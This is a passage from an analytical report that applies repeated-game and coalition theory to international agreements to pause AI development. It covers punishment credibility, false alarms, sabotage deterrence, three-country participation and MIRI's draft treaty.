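| Cost of monitoring | Baker and colleagues: $120 billion to replace 4 million chips | High: added devices may cost less, and Gan's units have no price in dollars |
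| Harm from disclosure | Coe and Vaynman's three historical settings | Very high for AI: the direction is clear, but the size is unknown |
| Effect of knowing a rival's position | Emery-Xu and colleagues: the result reverses at a decisiveness of 6 in one example | High: decisiveness is hard to estimate for a real race |

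## Responding to a violation

Detecting a breach deters cheating only if the cheater then ends up worse off than if it had complied. When no court or stronger power can impose a penalty, the other party must impose it, and will do so only if responding is still in its interest at that moment. In Gan's game, the victim responds by restarting development, which turns a secret advance into an open race.

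### What repeated play can enforce

The basic result on agreements without an enforcer is the folk theorem for repeated games. It applies when the same players play the same game repeatedly, with no known last round. If they care enough about later rounds, any average payoffs the game allows can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum it can secure however the others behave. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which players would actually carry out their threats. For three or more players, they add a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

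In Gan's table, each country can guarantee itself a payoff of 1.0 by advancing. A joint pause, which gives each country 2.5, is therefore sustainable, and so are many unequal arrangements. In the simplest strategy, both countries pause until one of them advances, and then both race forever. Complying is worthwhile if the next round counts for at least 32 percent as much as the current one, which is also the threshold for an agreement in equal stages.

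The theorem requires players to be patient, to see what the others did, and to expect the game to continue, because if they know which round is last, cooperation breaks down from that round backwards. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues found that a small chance of facing an irrational opponent can sustain cooperation even in a game with a known end. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that the outcome of a long game then depends on the kind of irrationality assumed, and a modeller can choose a kind that supports any outcome the endless game allows. The theorem therefore shows only that restraint is possible.

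### When one win ends the game

An AI race strains the folk theorem because a successful breakout may leave no later round in which to punish it. Suppose a country that cheats has a probability *z* of winning outright, after which it collects 3.2 in every round. If it fails, both countries race from the next round on. Let δ be the weight of the next round relative to the current one. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

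1.5 ≥ 2.2 × (1 − δ) + 2.2 × δ*z*.

When δ is 0.5, the agreement survives only if *z* is at most 36 percent. When δ is 0.9, the limit is 65 percent. The limit never rises above 68 percent, no matter how patient the countries are (own arithmetic).

In an ordinary repeated game, enough patience makes any finite gain from cheating too small to matter. In the race game, a patient country also gives more weight to the prize, which lasts as long as the punishment would have. As patience approaches its limit, a breakout must fail at least 32 percent of the time for deterrence to work, which is also the chance of detection required in Gan's one-round game. If a breakout always succeeds, the prospect of future cooperation cannot deter it. The parties must therefore be able to respond to a violation before it becomes decisive.

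In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace their development can rely on a threat to race because no lead is final. A firm that falls behind keeps earning profits and can always resume development.

### Would the victim restart?

Suppose A detects B's advance early enough to respond. A can't recover what it spent on monitoring, so it compares a payoff of 1.0 from restarting with 0.6 from waiting, and restarts. This satisfies Gan's condition for restarting, because the control A recovers is worth 1.2, which exceeds the 0.8 total for the extra development cost and the added risk to A's survival.

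If only the risk of a race increased, A would restart as long as that risk was no more than 53 percent. This limit depends on how much risk A's own response adds. If B's advance alone already carried a 35 percent risk, the limit would rise to 58 percent (own arithmetic).

A country that values survival more is also less likely to respond to a violation. With Gan's original risks, A no longer restarts if the value it puts on survival rises from 1 to above 3. If both countries valued survival at 4, each would get 5.2 from a joint pause, but a violator would get 5.6 if the other did not respond. The victim would get 3.0 by waiting and 2.8 by racing, so it would wait (own arithmetic). Each country would therefore be tempted to cheat, knowing that the other was too cautious to respond.

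A smaller response can be credible when a full one is not. Suppose a race carries a 60 percent risk, so restarting at full speed would give A only 0.4. If A could restart at half speed, it might keep the total risk at 40 percent, recover a quarter of control and incur a development cost of 0.5. A would then get 0.7, slightly more than it would get by waiting. B would get 1.6, well below the 2.5 from compliance but more than the 1.0 it would get from a full-speed race. Because the punishment is milder, the chance of detection needed to deter B rises from 32 to 44 percent (own arithmetic, with assumed figures for the half-speed restart).

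A government could also authorise a restart in advance and make it hard to cancel. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then start a race that nobody wanted.

The violator's own fear of disaster also gives the victim some protection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so when one firm pauses, its rival still has some reason to slow down. They use this to derive a minimum payoff for each firm and, for some parameter values, an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, including those in which neither firm can credibly threaten a race.

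### The temptation to forgive

Restarting the race is better for A than doing nothing, but once A has caught B, both might prefer to forget the breach and pause again, which would give each 2.5 instead of 1.0. If B expects this, the threat of a race no longer deters it. B gets 3.2 if its breakout succeeds and 2.5 if A catches and forgives it, so it does no worse by attempting a breakout than by continuing to pause.

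In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) object that players may agree to abandon a punishment that hurts the innocent along with the guilty. Subgame perfection does not rule out such punishments, because it only requires that no player wants to abandon them alone. Farrell and Maskin propose a stricter standard, under which an equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes a course of play that is worse for both players than one it prescribes at another point. A plan to pause until somebody cheats and then race forever fails this standard, because both players would rather go back to the pause.

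The standard solution is to make punishment profitable for the victim, so that it has no reason to forgive early. After a breach, the violator pauses while the victim advances alone, and then both return to the joint pause. During the punishment, the victim gets a payoff of 3.2 and the violator gets 0.6. The violator accepts this because refusing would restart the punishment.

With Gan's numbers, one round of this penance is enough to deter cheating if the next round counts for at least 37 percent as much as the current one (own arithmetic). A suitable punishment length can lower this threshold to 32 percent, the same as for an endless race. This agrees with *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986), which showed that patient players can support every outcome the folk theorem allows while the punisher always profits from punishing. *Renegotiation-Proof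 Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), a reply to the published version of van Damme's paper, reports that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires exactly the same patience with or without renegotiation.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in some other games. Farrell and Maskin calculate that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it, because a firm with a smaller share is hard to punish without its rival wanting to cancel the punishment. The theory is also less settled than its results for the prisoner's dilemma suggest. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found an error in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired the proof by making its conditions slightly stricter. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls a satisfactory treatment of renegotiation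 a longstanding challenge, and economists still use several competing definitions.

Penance, the standard repair, has a more practical defect in an AI race. It works because the game continues afterwards, but a victim that advances alone while the violator pauses may gain a decisive lead. The violator would then get a payoff of 0.6 and never return to 2.5, so it would refuse to pause and would race for a payoff of 1.0 instead. Penance would also raise the risk of catastrophe for both players from 10 to 20 percent.

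It would be safer for the violator to compensate the other player with something other than a capability lead. Suppose B stops when A catches it, gives up whatever it gained, and transfers assets worth *x* to A while both pause. B then complies if the chance of detection is at least 0.7/(0.7 + *x*), which is 50 percent for a transfer of 0.7 and 32 percent for a transfer of 1.5. The larger transfer deters cheating as well as a race does, without the added danger. B would not agree to transfer more than 1.5, because it would then do better by racing (own arithmetic).

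This works only if B can undo its advance. B can shut down or delete a model, but B's researchers will remember how they built it. The payment also gives A a reason to accuse B falsely, since A profits from every punishment. An agreement that makes punishment attractive to the victim therefore needs someone else to judge the evidence.

### When the alarm is false

Even an honestly run monitoring system will sometimes report a breach that did not happen. If the chance of a false alarm is 2 percent each month, the chance of none in 36 months is 0.98^36, or about 48 percent. If two countries each face that rate independently, the chance that neither has a false alarm in that time is about 23 percent (own arithmetic).

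Suppose that any alarm leads to a permanent race and that a race gives each country 1.0 whenever it begins. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent a month, joint restraint is worth 0.48 × 2.5 + 0.52 × 1.0 = 1.72 on average. Monitoring at Gan's starting level subtracts 0.86, which leaves each country with 0.86, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing from the start. The agreement would be worth joining only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1.5 percent a month (own arithmetic).

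The countries cannot solve this by ignoring doubtful alarms, as Green and Porter (1984) showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, the members of a cartel see the market price but not how much the other members sell, so a low price may mean that a member has cheated or that demand is weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price falls below a certain level, they will all compete for a fixed period and then resume the cartel. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the firms know that every price war is the result of weak demand. They still have to go through with it, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

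Punishments will therefore sometimes hit countries that complied, and they should be temporary. How long they must last depends on how well the alarm distinguishes cheating from compliance. Suppose countries receive Gan's payoffs every month and give each month 98 percent of the weight of the one before. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate is 2 percent and that, after any alarm, both countries race for a fixed time before pausing again. The table gives the shortest race that deters cheating (own calculation).

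| Monthly chance of an alarm if a country cheats | Shortest race that deters | Share of the gain from restraint that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2 months | 96% |
| 10% | 8 months | 87% |
| 5% | 31 months | 69% |
| 4% | 111 months | 53% |
| Below 3.9% | None is long enough | None |

With good monitoring, a short race is much better than a permanent one, which would leave only 51 percent of the gain in every row where it deters cheating. But Gan's starting level of monitoring is closer to the third row. Each month it produces 0.032 true findings, which together with false alarms give a cheater about a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm. A race of 31 months is nearly as long as the pause he considers. At that level of monitoring, the countries would gain more from better evidence than from a carefully chosen punishment. The table assumes that a month of cheating or racing leaves no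 lasting lead and that the countries survive the race, so it is too optimistic about racing as a routine punishment.

The evidence should also show who cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the folk theorem to players who see only noisy public signals. Its central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different patterns of signals. If a signal shows which player deviated, the others can punish that player by taking some of its benefits, and the group loses little. If the signal could have come from anyone, everybody has to suffer, as in the price wars. An inspection that finds chips missing from a particular country's registry can satisfy this condition, but a rumour that somebody is buying chips on the black market cannot.

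### Steps, disputes and exits

A second check before any response would greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it confirms one in ten false alarms and nine in ten real breaches. The monthly rate of false alarms then falls from 2 to 0.2 percent, and the chance of having none in 36 months rises to 93 percent. To make up for the breaches it misses, the countries have to raise monitoring by a ninth, from 0.032 to 0.035 findings per month. After accounting for monitoring, each country is about 0.44 better off than in a race, instead of 0.14 worse off (own arithmetic). In practice, they would need slightly more monitoring than this, because the remaining false alarms make compliance less valuable.

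The check and any dispute over its result take time. In Gan's baseline, the parties can lose at most 5.1 months of the response window at the start of the pause and 1.7 months a year later. Analysis, the dispute procedure and preparations for a restart all have to fit into that time. A procedure that gave each side 60 days to reply would be reasonable at first but would use up the entire margin after a year.

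The parties can save time by taking reversible measures before they have settled the facts. A treaty might set out the following steps:

1. An unexplained reading gives inspectors an immediate right to visit the site and obliges the host to explain it.
2. If the host refuses or the explanation fails, the suspect computers shut down while a technical panel examines the evidence. The other country may prepare to restart, but does not yet train new models.
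3. If the panel confirms a breach, the violator loses a deposit and has to accept closer monitoring.
4. If the violator continues, or the panel misses its deadline, the other country may resume development.

The early steps do little harm to an innocent country, so inspectors can order them on weak evidence. The last step requires stronger evidence, but a deadline keeps a violator from winning by delay. Refusing access is also grounds for escalation, because otherwise a cheater would always rather block inspectors and remain under suspicion than let them confirm the breach.

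Small penalties create a different risk. If a cheater gains more during the early steps than it loses to them, it can accept those penalties and stop just before the serious ones. With a payment of 0.2, for example, a country in Gan's game would cheat unless the chance of detection was at least 78 percent (own arithmetic). The treaty can start with a mild response only if the violator must also give up its gains or the penalty rises quickly with repeated violations.

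An exit clause gives a country that no longer wants the agreement an alternative to cheating. In Gan's baseline, leaving openly starts a race and yields a payoff of 1.0, compared with 2.5 for staying, so no country uses the clause. It becomes useful if circumstances change, for instance if a country comes to believe that a third state is about to win. Advance notice lets the other party prepare, provided inspections continue during the notice period. Otherwise, a country could announce its exit, expel the inspectors and gain several months of unobserved development.

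If a country loses little by leaving, it can also threaten to leave whenever it wants better terms, and both sides may give less weight to the future of the agreement. The parties could discourage such threats by keeping deposits at stake until the notice period ends. The right to suspend obligations after a confirmed breach should remain separate from these exit rules, because the victim of a violation shouldn't have to wait out a notice period.

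### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

When the future matters more to states, they have more reason to keep an agreement, as the folk theorem suggests. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) points out that they also have more reason to hold out for better terms before they agree. They must choose among many possible agreements, some better for one side and some better for the other, and the terms matter more if they expect the agreement to last. Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer from having no agreement until one gives in.

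In Gan's model, joint restraint gives the two countries 3.0 more in total than a race. If each country insists on 60 percent of this gain, the one that gives in gets 1.2 and the other gets 1.8. The standoff lasts 2.5 years on average if both discount the future by 10 percent a year, and five years if they discount it by 5 percent. These averages are this report's own arithmetic and assume an equilibrium in which neither side knows when the other will give in. Both discount rates are low enough to enforce a pause with yearly reviews, so the additional patience doubles the delay without helping enforcement.

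A slow negotiation may be a dispute over terms between governments that would keep their promises. More inspections would not end such a dispute and might prolong it by making the agreement more durable. By contrast, an approaching decisive capability gives both sides a reason to settle quickly, but it also weakens the threats that would enforce the settlement.

A change in the balance of power can also threaten terms that countries have already settled. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that two states may fight even when both know that a peaceful division would be better. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise that it won't use its future power to demand more. If it can't bind itself to that promise, its rival may prefer to fight now, before it weakens further.

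Suppose A would win 60 percent of strategic control in a race today but only 40 percent after a long pause. Racing would give A 1.24 today and 0.76 after the pause. After the shift, B can demand new terms that leave A with barely more than 0.76. If A expects this, it will race today, although joint restraint on the original terms would give it much more. B could prevent the race by compensating A in advance with at least 0.48, or by accepting limits that stop the shift (own arithmetic).

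Gan contrasts his agreement clock with the shifts in Powell's work because, in Gan's case, the response window shrinks while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. Governments that watch only the best models may therefore miss the change that gives one of them a reason to leave the agreement. A cap on chips would address both the shrinking window and Powell's problem, because it would limit how much stronger either side could become during the pause.

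### Sabotage instead of a race

A country that does not dare to restart could try to stop the violator's project. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have both outlined how a threat to sabotage or destroy data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to physical strikes on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does.

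Suppose that sabotage in Gan's game has a 70 percent chance of forcing B back into the pause and otherwise leaves A with the 0.6 it would get by waiting. A then expects 1.93 from sabotage, compared with 1.0 from restarting the race. If the race carried a risk of 80 percent, restarting it would give A −0.2, but sabotage would still be worth 1.93. Sabotage can therefore be credible when a threat to race is not. To deter B as strongly as a race does, a successful attack must also destroy something worth about 2.4 to B, because B still gets 3.2 whenever the attack fails. If a successful attack only returned B to the pause, B would get 2.5 and would have lost nothing by breaking the pause (own arithmetic).

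These figures leave out retaliation. If A would lose a further 10 in a war, restarting would be better than sabotage once the chance of war exceeded about 9 percent, and even waiting would be better above 13 percent (own arithmetic). Supporters of the strategy answer that states can begin with covert and limited attacks, make the steps of escalation clear in advance, and build data centres far from cities. Clear steps would reduce the danger of misunderstanding but not remove it, because a government whose most valuable industrial project has just failed may not know, or care, that its rival meant to stop there.

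Sabotage also requires a known target, and a project that used hidden or widely scattered data centres could survive an attack on the ones that had been found. Copies of a finished model are also easier to hide than the computers that trained it. However, large training runs still need thousands of chips and many staff, and an attack can be useful without being final. If restarting takes two months, Gan's agreement is supportable only until month 10.9. An immediate attack that set the violator back by two months would offset that delay and restore the baseline date of month 18.9 (own arithmetic). Sabotage is therefore more plausible as a way to gain time for another response than as a way to prevent superintelligence permanently.

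False alarms are most serious when the response is an attack. A country can apologise for an unnecessary inspection and return a deposit, but an attack on an innocent rival may end the agreement and start a war. With a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month, a country that attacked after every alarm would more likely than not attack an innocent rival within three years. Secret development can also be hard to distinguish from permitted work, so the parties would need to define precisely which activity justified an attack. More openness would help with both problems.

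But openness also helps an attacker. Inspectors must know where the data centres are, how they get their power and which computers matter most, and a saboteur needs the same information. Coe and Vaynman describe a conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets, and this is a severe form of it. A country that expects its partner to keep sabotage as an option has reason to conceal or disperse its facilities before signing, which would weaken the verification the agreement needs.

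## Bringing in the third player

Suppose countries A and B pause and country C does not. In the three-player table, A and B then get 0.6 each, the same as if all three raced, while C gets 3.2. The cost of monitoring then leaves A and B worse off than with no agreement. Each also has a strong reason to break the agreement, because a country that joins C in advancing gets 1.3. Payoffs and thresholds in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations, most of them from this table.

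C stands for a state, or a developer in a state, that neither A nor B can command. A third company inside A is a smaller problem, because A's government can bind it by law.

Bringing C into the agreement helps, but an agreement among three countries is harder to sustain than one between two. Each country gets 1.9 from joint restraint, 3.2 from an unanswered breakout and 0.6 from a race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 1.3/2.6, or 50 percent, up from 32 percent in Gan's two-country game. Each country also has less to gain from the agreement, so it will accept less monitoring. At Gan's cost of 27 per unit, the most it will accept is 1.3/27, or 0.048 findings per month. At that rate, reaching a 50 percent chance of a finding takes ln 2/0.048, or 14.4 months, compared with 6.9 months for two countries.

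In Gan's model, the follower catches up with a paused leader in 12 months, even at the start of a pause. Three countries with that response window could begin an agreement only if monitoring cost less than about 22.5 per unit.

### When the third player can be left out

A weak outsider does less damage. Let C's strength, *t*, run from 0 to 1. If A and B pause, C takes a share *t* of strategic control and adds 10*t* percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If several countries race, they divide control in proportion to their strength, with A and B counting as 1 each. While C races, A and B then each get

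- (0.9 − 0.1*t*)(3 − 2*t*) − 0.2 if both pause,
- (0.7 − 0.1*t*)(1 + 4/(2 + *t*)) − 0.8 if both race.

At full strength, these formulas give 0.6 in both cases, matching the original table. The last two columns below show the detection chance that keeps A and B from cheating each other and the response window they need at Gan's monitoring cost.

| C's strength | A and B pause | A and B race | Detection needed | Shortest workable window |
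|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.30 | 37% | 10.3 months |
| 0.10 | 2.29 | 1.20 | 34% | 10.5 months |
| 0.25 | 1.99 | 1.08 | 34% | 12.2 months |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 42% | 24.5 months |
| 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 64% | over 90 months |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | none |

Even without C, the window is 10.3 months rather than 6.9, because the risk of a two-country race is 30 percent in the three-player table, compared with 40 percent in Gan, so restraint removes less danger. With a 12-month window, A and B can leave C out as long as C's strength is below about 0.24. Halving the cost of monitoring would raise this limit to about 0.5.

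C will grow stronger while the others pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause on others, the next developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

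Even a much larger gap gives A and B little protection from an outsider. In Gan's simplified catch-up formula, an outsider with twice the follower's gap and the same research speed needs about 16 months to catch up instead of 12. With twice the gap and half the research speed, it needs about 21 months. A and B could safely ignore either outsider during a one-year pause, but not a three-year one.

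### Why members leave

Economists usually judge whether an agreement among several parties is stable by two conditions from a paper on cartels, *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). An agreement is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied these conditions to pollution treaties and found that stable agreements often have few members.

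A standard version of such models shows the reason. Each of *n* identical countries chooses how much effort to make. Every unit of effort adds 1 to each country's payoff, but a country also loses half the square of its own effort. A country acting alone chooses an effort of 1. The *k* members of a treaty count the benefit to one another, so each chooses *k*. Total effort is then *k*² + *n* − *k*. A member's payoff is that total minus *k*²/2, and an outsider's is that total minus 1/2.

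A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a treaty with *k* − 1 members. Staying is at least as good as leaving only if

*k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0,

which rules out any treaty with more than three members. If there are ten countries, three sign and secure about 12 percent of the possible gain. If there are a hundred, three still sign, and they secure about 0.1 percent. Barrett's general finding is similar: a self-enforcing treaty attracts many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

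The simple model allows a treaty of three, so this is less discouraging for three AI powers than it sounds. But with exactly three countries, each member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so a small disadvantage to membership would break up the treaty.

The AI game also differs from the pollution model in how the remaining members react when one leaves. In the pollution model, they continue to make an effort, so a member gains by leaving. In the AI game, the result of leaving openly depends on what the other two do next.

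| Response of the two remaining members | Payoff to the country that left | Payoff to each remaining member |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep pausing | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| They run one programme and share the result | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Both restart separately | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Leaving is better than the 1.9 from staying only if the remaining members choose the first response, and they would not, because each does better by restarting whatever the other does. The three-way pause is therefore internally stable against open departures, and the main threat to it is a secret departure. The pause would lose this stability if A and B had bound themselves to pause unconditionally.

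### When two members act together

Both stability conditions, like Nash equilibrium, test one country at a time. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) proposed a stricter test in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria*. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can gain by switching together to new plans that no smaller part of the group would then want to abandon.

Suppose A and B secretly break their agreement with C. If both advance, they get 1.3 each, less than the 1.9 each gets from the pause. They do better with a joint project in which A advances, B pauses and they share the result. The project is worth 3.2 + 0.6 = 3.8 in total, exactly what the two get together from the pause, so they would gain nothing by switching. Any chance that C would find out and respond would therefore deter them. They would also need a binding promise to share, since B would otherwise start its own programme.

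That balance depends on the value of control. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the joint project brings A and B 7.0, while the pause brings them 6.2. To deter them, C then needs a 21 percent chance of catching them. Deterring a country from cheating alone requires a 66 percent chance, so solo cheating remains harder to deter. But when two countries desert together, only one is left to detect it.

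Joint action weakens the punishment more. Suppose A and B catch C cheating. If both restart, each gets 0.6, the same as if both keep waiting. Together they would prefer the single shared programme, which gives them 0.9 each. C would then get 1.3 instead of 0.6. Because this punishment is milder, deterring C requires a 68 percent chance of detection instead of 50 percent, and the shortest workable window grows from 14.4 to 24 months.

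A three-party agreement should therefore specify what each victim will do after a breach. It could also rely on a penalty that does not require both victims to race, such as the loss of a deposit.

### Entry only when everyone signs

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, so they take effect only when a certain number of states, or certain named states, have joined. If the clause requires all three countries to join, C gets 0.6 by refusing and 1.9 by signing. Without the clause, C might refuse in the hope that the others would pause anyway.

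C will believe the clause only if A and B would abandon the pause should C refuse to join. At full strength this is plausible, because a two-country pause leaves A and B no better off than a race would. At a strength of 0.5, A and B would prefer to pause without C, but they would need a 24.5-month response window to hold each other to the agreement. With only 12 months they cannot enforce it, so C's refusal still leads to a race.

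If C is weak enough to leave out, the clause no longer gives it a reason to join. When C's strength is 0.2, A and B can sustain a pause alone and would be tempted to drop the requirement. If C's development costs and share of control are both proportional to its strength, it would then get 1.26 by staying out and racing, compared with 1.03 by joining.

Cheaper monitoring can therefore discourage C from joining. It allows A and B to do without a stronger C, so C has less reason to fear that its refusal will cause a race. At half the baseline monitoring cost, a C with a strength of 0.4 could expect 1.80 from staying out and 1.30 from joining.

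The clause also gives every country a veto, which it can use to demand better terms. C could insist on all strategic control, and A and B would still get 0.7 each if everyone kept the pause, slightly more than from a race. But A and B would not keep the pause for long, because with no share of control they would have much more to gain from cheating. Agreeing on how to divide control before adopting the clause would limit this pressure.

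### Making the length depend on who joins

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found another way to discourage staying out. In their model, countries pollute and invest in clean technology. Most prefer to stay out of a treaty that can regulate both emissions and investment, but many more may join if it can regulate only emissions.

The explanation lies in how countries expect to bargain later. A country with better technology can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask it to cut more at the next negotiation. Expecting this, it invests too little in technology. A long treaty postpones the next negotiation, but only a large coalition finds a long commitment worthwhile. A country that stays out therefore shortens the treaty, and it can lose more from this than it gains by free-riding.

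An AI agreement could use duration in the same way. Suppose A and B would pause for the full term if C joined, but only for a fraction *f* of it if C stayed out, after which all three would race. C's average payoff over the term would be 3.2*f* + 0.6(1 − *f*) if it stayed out and 1.9 if it joined, so joining is better for C when *f* is below one half.

The comparison with pollution is imperfect because C might gain a decisive lead during even a short pause, so the fallback would have to end before that could happen. But A and B would have their own reasons to keep it short, since C would be catching up and they would have less time to respond. That makes this threat easier to believe than a promise to have no agreement at all.

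### Rewards for members and penalties for outsiders

If C expects A and B to pause regardless, it will join only for a reward worth more than 1.3. A and B could provide this because C's participation raises each of their payoffs from 0.6 to 1.9. If each gave C 0.65, all three would be at least as well off as before. A and B would have to give the reward in instalments and stop if they caught C racing.

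Much smaller benefits can help to hold members together once they have joined. Suppose membership brings each country an extra benefit *b*, such as access to chips, and everyone loses it if the agreement collapses. The detection chance needed to deter cheating falls to

1.3/(2.6 + *b*).

A benefit of 0.4 lowers it from 50 to 43 percent and shortens the necessary window from 14.4 to 9.0 months, because members are also willing to pay for more monitoring. Even a benefit of 0.15, less than 4 percent of the value of complete strategic control, would be enough for a three-country agreement to begin with a 12-month window.

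A threat to penalize outsiders may not be credible. A general trade embargo usually hurts those who impose it, and A and B gain nothing by continuing it once C has clearly decided to stay out. Denying C advanced chips is a more credible threat because it benefits A and B whether or not C ever changes its mind. If chip controls reduce C's strength from 0.5 to 0.2, the payoff from pausing rises from 1.50 to 2.09 for both A and B.

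The same controls can change C's decision. At a strength of 0.5, C gets 2.05 by racing while the others pause and 1.42 by joining. If the controls cut its strength to 0.2, C gets only 1.26 by racing, so it prefers to join, provided the members offer it terms that reflect its original strength. The controls have to take effect before C can stockpile chips or produce its own.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

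A leader could share some of its technology with a laggard instead of paying it to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two rivals that accumulate knowledge over time. The first to develop transformative AI gets a large reward, but some discoveries along the way turn out to harm everyone. In the bargain the paper studies, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares discoveries of other kinds. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while they forgo weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its results may have changed since.

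They find that this bargain can work when cash payments fail. A leader that pays the laggard every year has a reason to continue only while the laggard could still return to the race. Once far enough ahead, the leader would stop paying, so the laggard rejects the offer from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, so the leader keeps honouring the deal.

In the three-player example, a leader's interest in paying for C's restraint falls quickly as C gets weaker. A and B each gain 1.3 from that restraint when C has full strength, 0.64 when its strength is 0.5, and only 0.12 when its strength is 0.1.

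According to Stafford and Trager, the gap between the rivals determines whether a bargain is possible. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind not to compete. If those advances are valuable and the stakes of winning are high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases a bargain requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small. They also report that the bargain does not require perfect monitoring by either side, and that it saves both from repeating the same research.

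In a pause, however, the sharing that makes the leader keep its promise also makes it easier for the laggard to break its own. If sharing halved the laggard's gap in Gan's simplified formula, the laggard's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8. Two countries could then still sustain an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost, but three could not. Sharing medical or industrial applications instead of training methods would reduce this danger but do less to preserve the laggard's threat to resume racing. Stafford and Trager's argument therefore applies better when the leader continues to develop permitted technology than when development stops completely.

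The bargain also has only two parties. With a third country, the leader would have to decide whether to share with both laggards, and each could pass on what it learned. Each laggard might also hope that the other's threat to race would be enough to make the leader keep its side of the bargain.

### Agreements inside agreements

A and B could sign an agreement first and later join C in a wider one, as an alternative to a permanent pact of two or a simultaneous agreement of three. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026, Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research) models such nested agreements, with linked carbon markets as its main example. In the model, players repeatedly form and cancel binding agreements while anticipating what will follow. An agreement can contain earlier ones, and cancelling an inner agreement also cancels every agreement built on it.

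Heitzig proves that three players, however patient they are, will with probability one reach an agreement that includes all of them, and that this agreement then lasts. If one member alone can cancel an agreement, the proof also requires that certain payoffs are not exactly tied. Without an agreement of all three, the players can only move back and forth between no agreement and a pact of two. Dissolving a pact requires the consent of at least one player that signed it, and that player cannot gain both by forming the pact and by dissolving it, so the cycle cannot continue. Whether four players could cycle forever is still an open question.

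The order of signing affects who gains. In Heitzig's model, the signatories to a new agreement divide what it adds over the previous situation. Suppose they divide it equally, and A and B have a pact to run one shared AI programme against C. Before the wider agreement, A and B get 0.9 each and C gets 1.3.

| Route to the three-way pause | A and B each get | C gets | C's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
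| All three sign at once | 1.90 | 1.90 | 33% |
| A and B first form a pact with a shared programme | 1.77 | 2.17 | 41% |
| A and B first pause unconditionally | 1.03 | 3.63 | 81% |

Each country would therefore like to be the last to sign. A and B can start alone without losing much if their pact lets them respond to C's progress. If they simply stop and then invite C to join, they give C most of the bargaining power.

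Heitzig's result needs the strong assumptions that side payments are unlimited, agreements are binding, and nobody cheats in secret. His model also does not let one member withdraw while the others stay together, although this kind of withdrawal is what keeps pollution treaties small. In his three-player example of a shared public good, each country gets 0.450 if all three sign an agreement at once, but a country would get 0.472 if it could leave while the other two stayed together. The theorem is therefore better evidence that three players will eventually stop forming and dissolving pacts than that none of them will leave.

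It also sets no deadline, and C's capability keeps growing during any delay. As in Fearon's bargaining model, patient players can hold out for better terms, and faster negotiation has the same effect because players lose less by waiting another round.

### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Their draft, published in November 2025, combines most of these remedies. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The halt would last until the danger had passed,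 possibly for decades.

The draft reserves important benefits for members. They could keep using AI chips under supervision, and they would normally get approval to sell chips to each other. Sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members would normally be refused. Scher and colleagues add that members could stop outsiders from renting chips remotely or using AI models over the internet. These measures weaken an outsider and give it a reason to join, as in the example above.

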